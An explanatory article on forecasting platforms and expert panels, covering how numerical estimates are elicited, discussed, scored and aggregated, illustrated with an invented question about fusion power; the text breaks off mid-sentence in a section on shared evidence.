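# Platforms for posting, discussing and revising numerical estimates on disputed questions

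## How a numerical disagreement is posted, discussed and revised

Some websites and research exercises ask people who disagree about an uncertain question to answer in numbers. Each contributor gives an *estimate*, which can be a single quantity, a probability or a probability distribution, and usually adds a *rationale*, a short written explanation. Contributors read and comment on one another's estimates, and may submit a *revision*, a later estimate. The organisers combine everyone's estimates into an *aggregate*, one figure or distribution for the group. If events eventually settle the question under rules the organisers wrote beforehand, a step forecasters call the question's *resolution*, the organisers can also score each contributor against what happened.

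The public forecasting site Metaculus works this way, as do many of the expert panels that advise health agencies. This method differs from an opinion poll, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, because a poll asks for preferences and often has no right answer. It also differs from a prediction market, where participants buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as a probability estimate. Research on such platforms has mostly examined whether seeing other people's figures makes the individual or the group more accurate, and whether discussion narrows a disagreement and, if so, whether it does so for good or bad reasons.

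### Why the answers are numbers

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling a senior State Department reader that he took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The reader was jolted, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had in mind when they agreed the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed while discussing the draft.

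Official definitions have not stopped people from reading the same probability phrase differently. In a 2026 quiz that Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people put percentages on common phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread, although British government guidance defines it as 40–50%. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* describes a survey in which policy offices consistently read the same phrases as lower odds than intelligence analysts did.

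The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look more rigorous than it is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015 with US intelligence funding. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into and measured how much this reduced accuracy. The average error score worsened by 31% with two categories, roughly "we judge that it will" and "we judge that it won't", and by 12% with three. With the seven-step vocabulary that American intelligence analysts now use, it worsened by 0.7% overall and by 6% for the *superforecasters*, the top 2% of performers each year.

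For most people, using seven phrases carefully instead of numbers loses very little accuracy, at least on questions like these, which the forecasters answered on average 76 days before closing. Kent gave a stronger argument for numbers, which is that they let two people see that they disagree and by how much. On a scale of seven equal steps, 2% and 10% get the same phrase, though the second is five times the first.

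### One question, from wording to revision

Suppose somebody posts this invented question: "Will a fusion power plant supply electricity to a public grid before 1 January 2035?"

The fusion question needs rules before anyone can answer it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use what they call the clairvoyance test: a clairvoyant who knew the whole future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. The fusion question fails this test because it doesn't specify whether a plant counts if it feeds the grid for only five minutes, or if it draws more power than it gives back. Metaculus once asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", and had to throw the question out because researchers define the word differently. Metaculus staff now resolve a question as Ambiguous when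 nobody can establish the facts, as with one on whether Russian troops had entered Kyiv in sufficient numbers, and annul it when the facts are clear but the wording is not. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

Three contributors now answer. Each gives a *blind estimate*, one made before seeing anybody else's. Ines says 2%, Marek 10% and Ruth 60%.

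The organisers have already chosen to ask for the probability of a yes-or-no event rather than for a date. Two people who both give 2045 as their best guess may differ widely on the chance that the event happens by 2035. A full distribution over dates would show that difference, but it would take contributors more work. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), which compares five procedures for questioning experts in health care, describes two common ways to elicit a distribution. Fixed-interval methods divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of each. Variable-interval methods ask for the values at set probabilities, such as the dates by which the contributor sees a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of the event. Soares and colleagues suggest that experts without much statistical training may find the bins easier.

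Another choice is whether to show the names of Ines, Marek and Ruth. Showing them lets readers weigh Ruth's 60% by how her earlier estimates turned out, while hiding them makes it harder for a junior contributor to defer to a senior one. The community can also be closed to outsiders. The developer who posts as Ozzie built Foretold.io partly because organisations wanted to forecast in private.

A site can show other contributors' estimates always, only after a delay, or never. Metaculus hides the group estimate when a question first opens so that the earliest answers do not bias later ones. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a second reason for hiding it in tournaments. The group estimate scores better than most individuals, so a contributor could earn a decent score by copying it, without adding any information.

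The three participants then give their reasons. Ines writes that the first plant of any new kind takes more than a decade to license and build. Marek has adjusted the dates that companies announce to allow for the usual delays. Ruth points out how many companies promise to deliver power by the early 2030s. When Marek asks how she gets as high as 60%, she says she would count a machine that fed the grid for a few minutes, whereas Ines had in mind a plant that sells power all year round. A moderator amends the rules to require a net supply over 24 continuous hours and asks all three to restate their figures before arguing any further. Ines now says 3%, Marek 10% and Ruth 30%. The clearer rule has narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest figures from 58 points to 27, although nobody has yet changed their mind about fusion.

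(On a live site that amendment would have a cost. Metaculus makes such clarifications sparingly, because they can damage the scores of people who forecast in good faith on another reasonable reading.)

Arithmetic errors can also make people who agree appear to disagree. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100, or 63.4%. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others in effect average them and stay at 1%. Three contributors with identical views of the danger could therefore post 1%, 63% and 100%. A long discussion of geopolitics would not reconcile their estimates, but asking each of them for the yearly figure would.

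Any disagreement that remains after these checks is about the world. Commenters can then help by looking for a *crux*, a sub-question whose answer would change somebody's estimate. Ruth might say that she will drop to 5% if no regulator has licensed a plant by 2030, and Ines might say that she will move to 20% if one has. This gives them a smaller question, whether a regulator will license a plant by 2030, which will resolve sooner than the original one.

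Organisers steer this conversation to widely varying degrees. In one procedure that Soares and colleagues compare, a trained facilitator leads the group to a joint answer, asking if necessary what a rational and impartial observer would conclude from the discussion. In others, the experts have no contact or see only summaries of one another's answers between rounds. Soares and colleagues warn that pressing for consensus can make the final range artificially narrow, so that a reader sees less uncertainty than the experts feel. Discussion on Metaculus is open, within rules of etiquette.

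After the exchange, Ruth moves to 25%, Ines moves to 4%, and Marek's estimate stays the same. Some protocols permit exactly one revision, so researchers can compare estimates from before and after the discussion. Metaculus lets people revise until the question closes, and by default it withdraws an estimate after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. This keeps the group estimate current but makes the effect of discussion harder to measure, because if Ruth changes her estimate in the third year, she may be responding to Ines's argument or to the news. The group's middle estimate (the median) is still 10%, while the mean has fallen from 24% to 13%, so the group will appear to have moved only if the organisers publish the mean.

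Organisers also decide whether to reward contributors for accuracy, for persuading others, or not at all. Metaculus gives prizes for accuracy and separately ranks comments each week, with readers' "change my mind" votes making up 40% of the ranking. *Ex Quaerum*, a platform for scientific disputes proposed in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022), would also keep the accuracy score separate from reward points for clear questions, a wide range of viewpoints and reaching consensus. Rewarding consensus looks risky, since contributors can reach it by giving way.

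### Scoring the estimates

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a plant qualifies in time, Ruth's blind 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16; if none does, it scores (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Studies may report scores on different scales, because some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the number, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* shows.

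The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For Ruth's 60% it is ln 0.60 = −0.51 if the plant arrives and ln 0.40 = −0.92 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and higher is better. (Some authors flip the sign and speak of log loss, among them *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026).)

The Brier and log scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the plant arrives, Ines's blind 2% gets a Brier score of 0.96, and a rival's 0.1% gets 0.998, which is barely worse. Their log scores are −3.9 and −6.9. Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast rare and consequential events, where the difference between 2% and 0.1% matters.

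Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Not every scoring rule has this property. The Scores FAQ gives the example of a rule that awards contributors the probability they gave to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

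*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about a fifth of the days for which they say 20%. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning can also be well calibrated, but that forecast doesn't help anyone plan for a particular day. Calibration can't be judged from a single question.

Scores also need many questions to distinguish a better forecaster from a worse one. If the true chance of each event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% gains 0.07 Brier points over one who says 60% whenever the event happens and loses 0.13 whenever it does not, for an average advantage of 0.01 per question. With these figures, it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting an especially "sample-hungry" ability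 to measure.

### Questions that resolve soon, in decades, or never

If each question resolves within a few months, researchers can collect hundreds of resolved questions. They can then measure accuracy and calibration, identify who has a good record, and check whether revisions made estimates more accurate. Most knowledge of forecasting skill comes from such questions.

When forecasts span decades, evidence of their accuracy arrives too slowly to guide revisions. Tetlock and colleagues asked experts in 1988 and 1997 to estimate which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 whether borders would change. They could not fully score the 25-year forecasts until 2022, and some of the forecasts about nuclear war run to 2097. The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small and the probability scale was flawed, and nobody could fix either afterward. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate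 do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that every properly designed experiment on the subject would take at least ten years to produce results. In the meantime, researchers can measure how much people revise their estimates, how far apart those estimates remain, and whether they are consistent, for instance whether a contributor's 25-year risk estimate fits their 5-year estimate.

Some questions never resolve because they concern something that did not happen, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 under a national mask mandate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose scoring answers to such questions against other people's answers. They split skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. Each forecaster is therefore making an *intersubjective forecast*, a prediction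 of what other participants will estimate. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other group to work carefully will do the same, because that is the best way to match its median.

A prize for agreement does not guarantee honest research, because three forecasters can all win it by answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that this shortcut is ruled out if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the research regardless, and if all expect honest research to lead to the same answer.

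The researchers also randomly assigned 1,284 people to be scored against the real outcome, scored against a panel of superforecasters, or not scored. Participants answered ten questions that would settle within the month, on matters such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. On a standardised error measure where lower is better, the medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. When the researchers scored the whole distribution instead of the middle estimate, scoring against the real outcome was a slightly better incentive than scoring against the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

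The result is encouraging, but the researchers used questions with answers they could check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the forecasters predicted a fixed expert panel, whereas in the proposed method the groups predict each other. A further difficulty for anyone interested in disagreement is that a forecaster loses money by using knowledge the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make this rare. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This answer works for obscure articles, but it does less for a contributor whose advantage is a better argument, because others may hear the argument and reject it.

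### Accurate people, an accurate aggregate, and agreement

People who set up such platforms may want each contributor to become more accurate, the aggregate to become more accurate, or the contributors to agree. Discussion can make contributors more accurate and bring them into agreement while making the aggregate less accurate. Suppose two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One says 60 and the other says 140, so each is off by 40, but their average is exactly right. After talking, both settle on 80. They now agree and each is off by only 20, but their average is also off by 20.

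The conversation may have been conducted properly, but it stopped the errors from cancelling each other out. A common and more worrying cause of this loss is *herding*, where people move towards others' figures in a way that keeps their own information out of the aggregate. If Ruth and Ines had both just looked at the median and entered 10%, they would have agreed exactly and the median would not have changed, but the record would not have included whatever Ruth knew about fusion companies.

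Researchers who measure only the spread of estimates cannot tell these cases apart. Ruth's estimate went from 60% to 25%. Someone who saw only those two figures would think argument had moved her by 35 points, but 30 of those points came from the change to the rules.

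## How separate estimates are combined into one

Forecasting sites usually show a single figure for each question, and the organisers have to choose the formula that produces it. Ines, Marek and Ruth gave blind estimates of 2%, 10% and 60% on fusion power, which four reasonable formulas combine into 24%, 13%, 10% and 5.5%. Which formula to trust depends largely on why the three people differ. The plain average is the easiest to analyse, because simple algebra relates its error to the errors of the individual estimates.

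### Why an average beats the average contributor

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 40. They say 10, 20 and 60, so their average is 30. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, with a mean of 566.7, but the squared error of their average is only 100. The difference, 466.7, equals the variance of the three estimates, (400 + 100 + 900) / 3.

The same relation holds for any set of numbers. Call one person's estimate x, the group's average m and the true value t. Then x − t = (x − m) + (m − t), and squaring both sides gives

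(x − t)² = (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t).

Now average this over everybody. The last term vanishes, because people's distances above and below their own average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)².

The squared error of the group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. The social scientist Scott Page teaches this as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) also proves it for weighted averages, provided every term uses the same weights.

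Because the spread is never negative, the average is never worse than the typical contributor. In *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the inference that everyone should therefore adopt the average. The identity compares the group with its average member, not with any particular one. If the true value had been 15, the group's estimate of 30 would have been off by 15, while the people who said 10 and 20 would each have been off by 5.

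If the original three talk and revise their estimates to 25, 30 and 35, with the true value still 40, each of them improves. Their average individual squared error drops from 566.7 to 116.7, a fall of 450, and the spread falls by the same amount. But their mean is still 30, so the group's squared error is still 100.

The aggregate can improve only if the upward and downward revisions do not cancel out. If the two low estimates had risen to 30 and 35 while the high one had fallen only to 55, the mean would have stayed at 40. A wide spread is not valuable in itself, since the group was equally wrong with a spread of 466.7 and a spread of 16.7.

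Recruiting more people helps only up to a point. Page's slides also split the expected squared error of an average of n people into

bias² + variance / n + covariance × (n − 1) / n.

Bias is how far people miss in the same direction on average, variance is how much individual errors scatter, and covariance is how far any two people's errors go together. Take a bias of 10, a variance of 400 and a covariance of 100. One person has an expected squared error of 500, a hundred people have 203, and ten thousand have 200. Only the scatter averages away. (Letting contributors see one another's figures can raise the covariance.)

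### Mean, median or odds

With probabilities, organisers mostly choose among four simple rules. The last column below changes one input, Ines's 2%, to 0.1%.

| Rule | 2%, 10%, 60% | 0.1%, 10%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 23.4% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | 5.2% |

The geometric mean of odds combines estimates after converting them to odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Estimates of 2%, 10% and 60% become odds of 0.0204, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0034, the cube root of that is 0.150, and converting back to a probability gives 0.150 / 1.150, or 13.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds produces the same answer, which is why many researchers call the rule the mean of log-odds.

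Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each formula gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when exactly one of several alternative cases applies and each contributor describes a different one. For example, if Ines, Marek and Ruth each have a one-in-three chance of having the right picture of the fusion industry, the chance of a plant is 24%. The geometric mean is correct when the contributors are repeating the same evidence. If they started from a common view and then found separate evidence, neither rule is correct, and the organiser should multiply the odds and correct for the starting point.

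That correction can be very large. If the three began at 50% and each then found independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives a combined probability of 0.3%. If they instead began at 10%, Marek has learned nothing, Ruth has found strong evidence in favour, Ines has found evidence against, and the combined probability is about 22%.

The median doesn't depend on how far the extreme estimates are from the rest. It suits a site where those estimates are mostly jokes, typing errors or misreadings of the question, but it also discards an outlying estimate of, say, 0.1% if the person who posted it happens to know something. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of estimates at each end and averages the rest, is a compromise for larger panels.

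A single estimate of 0% forces the geometric mean to 0% regardless of the others, and *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes this sensitivity near zero. Adding one uninformative estimate to a confident group shifts the mean more than the mean of log-odds. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), researchers run an AI forecaster five times and record any failed run as 50%. If the other four runs give 95%, the failure lowers the mean by about nine percentage points and the mean of log-odds, converted back to a probability, by about four.

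A version of the error identity also holds for the geometric mean, with the log score in place of squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) generalises the identity to other measures of error, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies that result to probability forecasts. For estimates of 2%, 10% and 60%, the pooled 13.1% gets a log score 0.21 better than the average of the three contributors' scores, whether or not the plant arrives.

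The choice between mean and median hardly matters when estimates are close together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combines ten forecasts by one AI system and reports Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. Human crowds produce more outliers, and in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) the median of the first thirty forecasts on a question generally beat the mean.

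### When to make the aggregate more extreme

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways in which combining estimates can help. It can cancel random error, correct bias, and pool information that different people hold. Pooling information sometimes justifies a more confident estimate than any contributor gave.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the chance of the two-headed coin at 2/3, because that coin produces heads twice as often. A second forecaster also says 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right aggregate is 2/3, but if the second saw a separate flip of the same coin, which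 also landed heads, the right aggregate is 4/5. The organiser receives two reports of 2/3 either way and cannot tell from them whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

*Extremizing* means pushing an aggregate probability away from 50% to correct for information that forecasters do not share. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power above 1. In the coin example, a power of 2 turns odds of 2 into odds of 4, or a probability of 4/5. For the fusion question, a power of 1.5 turns odds of 0.150 into 0.058, which lowers the aggregate from 13.1% to about 5.5%.

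The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. It is 1 if everyone saw the same coin flip and 10 if ten people each saw a different one. Even when the evidence is separate, though, the right power is not always the number of forecasters. In a variant from Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and the question is whether tomorrow's flip will be heads. One observed head again justifies 2/3, but two separate heads justify only 3/4.

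Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, the probability scale has ends. Someone who believes 98% can mistakenly report 88% but not 108%, so random error pulls the mean towards 50%. This does not affect the median and arguably does not affect the mean of log-odds. Second, sensible people keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. That caution is right for each individual, but the group has seen more evidence than any one member, so the mean, the median and the mean of log-odds all end up too close to 50%.

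In an early large test, an extremizing formula with one adjustable parameter beat several widely used alternatives on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*). The post *Aggregating forecasts* gives the best-fitting range of that parameter as 1.161 to 3.921. That is a very wide range for anyone who has to pick a value, since its two ends produce 10% and 0.06% on the fusion question.

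Moving away from 50% makes sense if forecasters would have started at 50% without their particular evidence. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) therefore defines extremizing more precisely as moving away from a prior probability. If Ines, Marek and Ruth all began at 10%, their pooled 13.1% is slightly above that prior, so the same power of 1.5 raises it to 14.9% instead of lowering it to 5.5%. For quantities such as costs or dates, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise moves the combined estimate away from a prior average.

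In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla compared these rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

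The bottom row slightly overstates the benefit of extremizing, because Sevilla chose the powers (1.50 and 1.55) to fit these same questions. A rule by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden provides stronger evidence because it sets the power from theory, using only the number of forecasters. The power approaches 1.73 for large groups. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the rule also scored 0.111 when it pushed estimates away from 50%, and 0.106 when it pushed them away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes. Nobody could have known that share exactly beforehand.

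Neyman, commenting on Sevilla's post, expects that estimates should be extremized less when forecasters differ less, since those forecasters probably share more information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that the best aggregate is sometimes less extreme than the average. Both points matter on a platform with open discussion. Once Ruth has read Ines's reasons, her estimate includes some of Ines's evidence, and a formula that assumes the two are independent would count that evidence twice.

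### Giving some people more weight

In Sevilla's table, giving recent estimates more weight improves the score by 0.013 to 0.016, while switching among the three unextremized rules improves it by at most 0.008. Older estimates cannot reflect the latest news. Weighting by recency is the easiest improvement for a new site to adopt because it requires no record of anyone's skill.

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy requires resolved questions. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* describes SAGE, a system that combined human and machine forecasts in a competition with 1,085 users and 398 problems. SAGE gave more weight to forecasters with better assessed skill. It also adjusted for overconfidence, since some crowds need the opposite of extremizing.

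Forecasters with weaker records can still be worth including. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 forecasters built from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They learned the weights for combining forecasts on one set of questions and tested them on another. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Each comparison included about 70 pairs, so luck may have helped the winning pair. Still, in all 16 comparisons a pair of weaker models came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score, and adding more models did not reliably help.

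If no question has resolved yet, organisers can fall back on peers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) scores each forecaster against other people's reports and gives more weight to those who score well. This relies on the crowd being right often enough for closeness to it to signal skill. (Sites can also weight forecasts by the quality of the written rationale.)

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which analysts use with small expert panels, tests the experts more directly. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain the procedure in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For example, analysts might ask a panel on vaccination in 2030 about figures that an official report will publish the following month. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a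 high value, which they judge the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

The analysts then count how many of the true answers fell in each part of the expert's ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did. A second score rewards informative answers, because an expert could always capture the true answer by giving an extremely wide range. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

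Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% had a calibration score under 0.05 on the seed questions, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject the idea that an expert's stated ranges were right. Across 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, the performance-weighted aggregate was clearly better calibrated than the equally weighted one in 51%, clearly worse in 8%, and about the same in the rest. It was also more informative in the great majority of the studies.

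These comparisons are biased toward Cooke's method because the analysts judged the aggregates on the same seed questions that had set the weights, but Hanea and Nane cite tests on held-out questions that also favoured it. They also acknowledge that equal weights often do well if the client wants only a best guess; the advantage of performance weights is in the ranges. The assumption that most needs scrutiny is that skill on seed questions carries over to the real ones. For fusion in 2035, analysts could ask about unpublished delays at reactors now under construction, but an expert who judges those well may have little insight into a technology that has never reached the market.

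### Asking people to predict one another's answers

When a minority knows the truth and the majority shares a plausible mistake, no average of their answers will recover the truth. It can sometimes be recovered by also asking people to predict what others will say.

Suppose 65% of a group believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 70% of people to say Philadelphia because they know the mistake is common. On average, the group predicts that 83% will say Philadelphia and 17% will not. In fact, 35% do not, about twice the predicted share. Rejecting Philadelphia is therefore the *surprisingly popular* answer, and the method selects it over the majority's answer.

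The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. It assumes that people who hold a view they know is rare do so because they are better informed, but a fringe belief can also be more common than predicted. If 10% of a group hold such a belief and expect 5% of people to share it, while everyone else expects 2%, the group's average prediction is 2.3%. The belief is then more than four times as common as predicted, but it may still be false.

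*Pivoting* uses people's predictions of one another's answers to correct an average for information that everyone shares. Suppose the true value is 100, everyone has read the same report suggesting 60, and each person also has private evidence, which averages 100 across the group. If people give the report and their own evidence equal weight, their average estimate is 80. Every person's estimate includes the report, so adding more people will not remove its effect.

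The organiser then asks each person to predict the group's average. Each person knows that the others have read the report, and their best guess about the others' private evidence is their own estimate. Their predictions therefore average 70, halfway between the report's figure of 60 and the group's actual average of 80. The actual average is 10 above the average prediction, which shows that the private evidence points higher than the report. The simplest version of pivoting adds this gap once, giving 90. An organiser who knew that people had given their private evidence half the weight would add the gap twice, giving 100. Real contributors may weigh evidence badly or have little idea what others think, so the correction can be too large or even in the wrong direction.

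### When opinion falls into two camps

Suppose half of a panel estimates 5% and the other half 95%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%. A panel in which everyone says 50% gets the same result, but everyone in the first panel thinks the question is nearly settled, and it would be well worth finding out why they disagree. The median is also unstable in a panel split this way, since one more estimate of 5% would lower it from 50% to 5%.

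Two ways of averaging experts' probability distributions can give very different results. Hanea and Nane give an example in which one expert's low, middle and high values for a percentage are 5, 15 and 25, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the probabilities that the two experts assign to each possible value keeps a separate peak around each expert's middle value, and leaves only about a 1.4% chance that the truth lies between 25 and 40. Averaging their low, middle and high values instead gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a range centred on a figure that both experts consider very unlikely.

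A platform can show whether contributors fall into separate camps by plotting every estimate as a dot or drawing a histogram. A bar that covers the middle half of the estimates is less useful, because it looks the same whether those estimates are spread evenly along it or clustered at its ends. If contributors submit full distributions, the platform should also let readers distinguish each contributor's uncertainty from the differences between contributors.

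Organisers who want to rank questions by disagreement need a way to measure it. The standard deviation is familiar, but in percentage points 0.1% and 1% are closer together than 50% and 52%, even though the first pair differ tenfold. The forecasting company Mantic proposes measuring how much people's scores on Metaculus' *peer score* would vary, averaged over the possible outcomes. This measure is zero when everybody agrees. A peer score is a contributor's log score minus the average for everyone on the question, and organisers can work it out for each possible outcome before the question resolves. If a fusion plant arrives in time, Ruth's blind estimate would score 250 points, Marek's −9 and Ines's −241. If none does, they would score −82, 35 and 47.

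A wide spread of estimates may only mean that a question is hard. A statistical model by Satopää et al. estimates difficulty and expert disagreement separately for each question, but readers can't tell from either number what people disagree about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will match humans at most work. They recommend telling decision-makers whether experts differ over facts, theories of how the technology develops, or values. A platform can do that only if it publishes forecasters' rationales next to the spread.

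## Models of what happens when people see each other's figures

When Ruth posts 60% on a question about fusion power, Ines learns something even before Ruth explains it, since Ruth presumably had a reason for choosing that figure. Theorists have worked out how far Ines should revise her own figure in response, and what happens to the group's figure when people copy each other too much or refuse to revise because changing their minds would look bad.

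### When rational people must agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two rational people must give an event the same probability if they started from the same prior probability, before receiving any private information, and their current estimates are *common knowledge*. Estimates are common knowledge when both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

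Aumann's illustration uses the same coin of unknown bias as Neyman's example. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may have to revise and announce new figures several times before they agree, because 2/3 could reflect one toss or a hundred.

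During such an exchange, even repeating a figure can be informative. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and the event happens in cases 1 and 4. Ines can tell only whether the truth is in the first pair of cases or the second, and Marek can tell only whether it is case 4. The truth is case 1. Ines says 50%, which she would have said in any of the four cases, and Marek says 33%. Then Ines says 50% again. If the truth had been case 3, she would have learned that from Marek's answer and dropped to 0%. Marek can therefore rule out case 3, and he moves to 50%. Aumann uses the same four cases to show why common knowledge matters, since each person could predict the other's first figure and they still disagreed.

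*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates the pair's 1982 proof that these exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possible cases is finite. Before that, the two people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Any finite list of alternating estimates could be the start of a rational conversation, provided that nobody says 0% or 100% and is then contradicted. In one of the paper's examples, two people both say 25% twice and then both switch to 75%. So if two forecasters stick to different estimates for twenty rounds, that doesn't prove that either is being unreasonable.

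Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two such people can probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Halving ε may thus take about four times as much communication.

Even then, the figure they agree on can leave out most of what they know. Suppose Ines and Marek each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the two coins match. Both say 50% whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although comparing coins would settle the question. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) calls this a *false consensus*. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove that if people's information has diminishing returns, so that each piece adds less when they already have the others, then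 people who nearly agree are also close to what they would conclude from all their information together. The coins don't meet this condition, because knowing how one landed is useless without knowing the other. This is a good argument for posting rationales as well as numbers, since Ines and Marek could settle the question by each writing a sentence about how their coin landed.

Any of Aumann's conditions can fail on a real platform. Ruth and Ines may have started with different views of how often new technologies arrive on time, in which case the theorem does not apply to them. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, but he considered this inconclusive evidence against common priors because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias. Contributors may also post figures that differ from their real estimates to win a prize or protect their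 reputation. A site that displays only the median does not show individual estimates, so it does not make them common knowledge.

Few people could carry out the reasoning about case 3 with a hundred other contributors, so later theorists have tried to do without the assumption of perfect updating. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), for instance, replaces it with calibration conditions that a practical learning algorithm can meet.

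### Counting shared evidence twice

Suppose Ines and Marek each have a private measurement of some quantity, and both have read the same published measurement. All three are equally precise, with independent errors whose variance is 1. Each person reports the average of the two measurements they have, which is the best either can do alone and has an error variance of 0.5. The mean of their reports is

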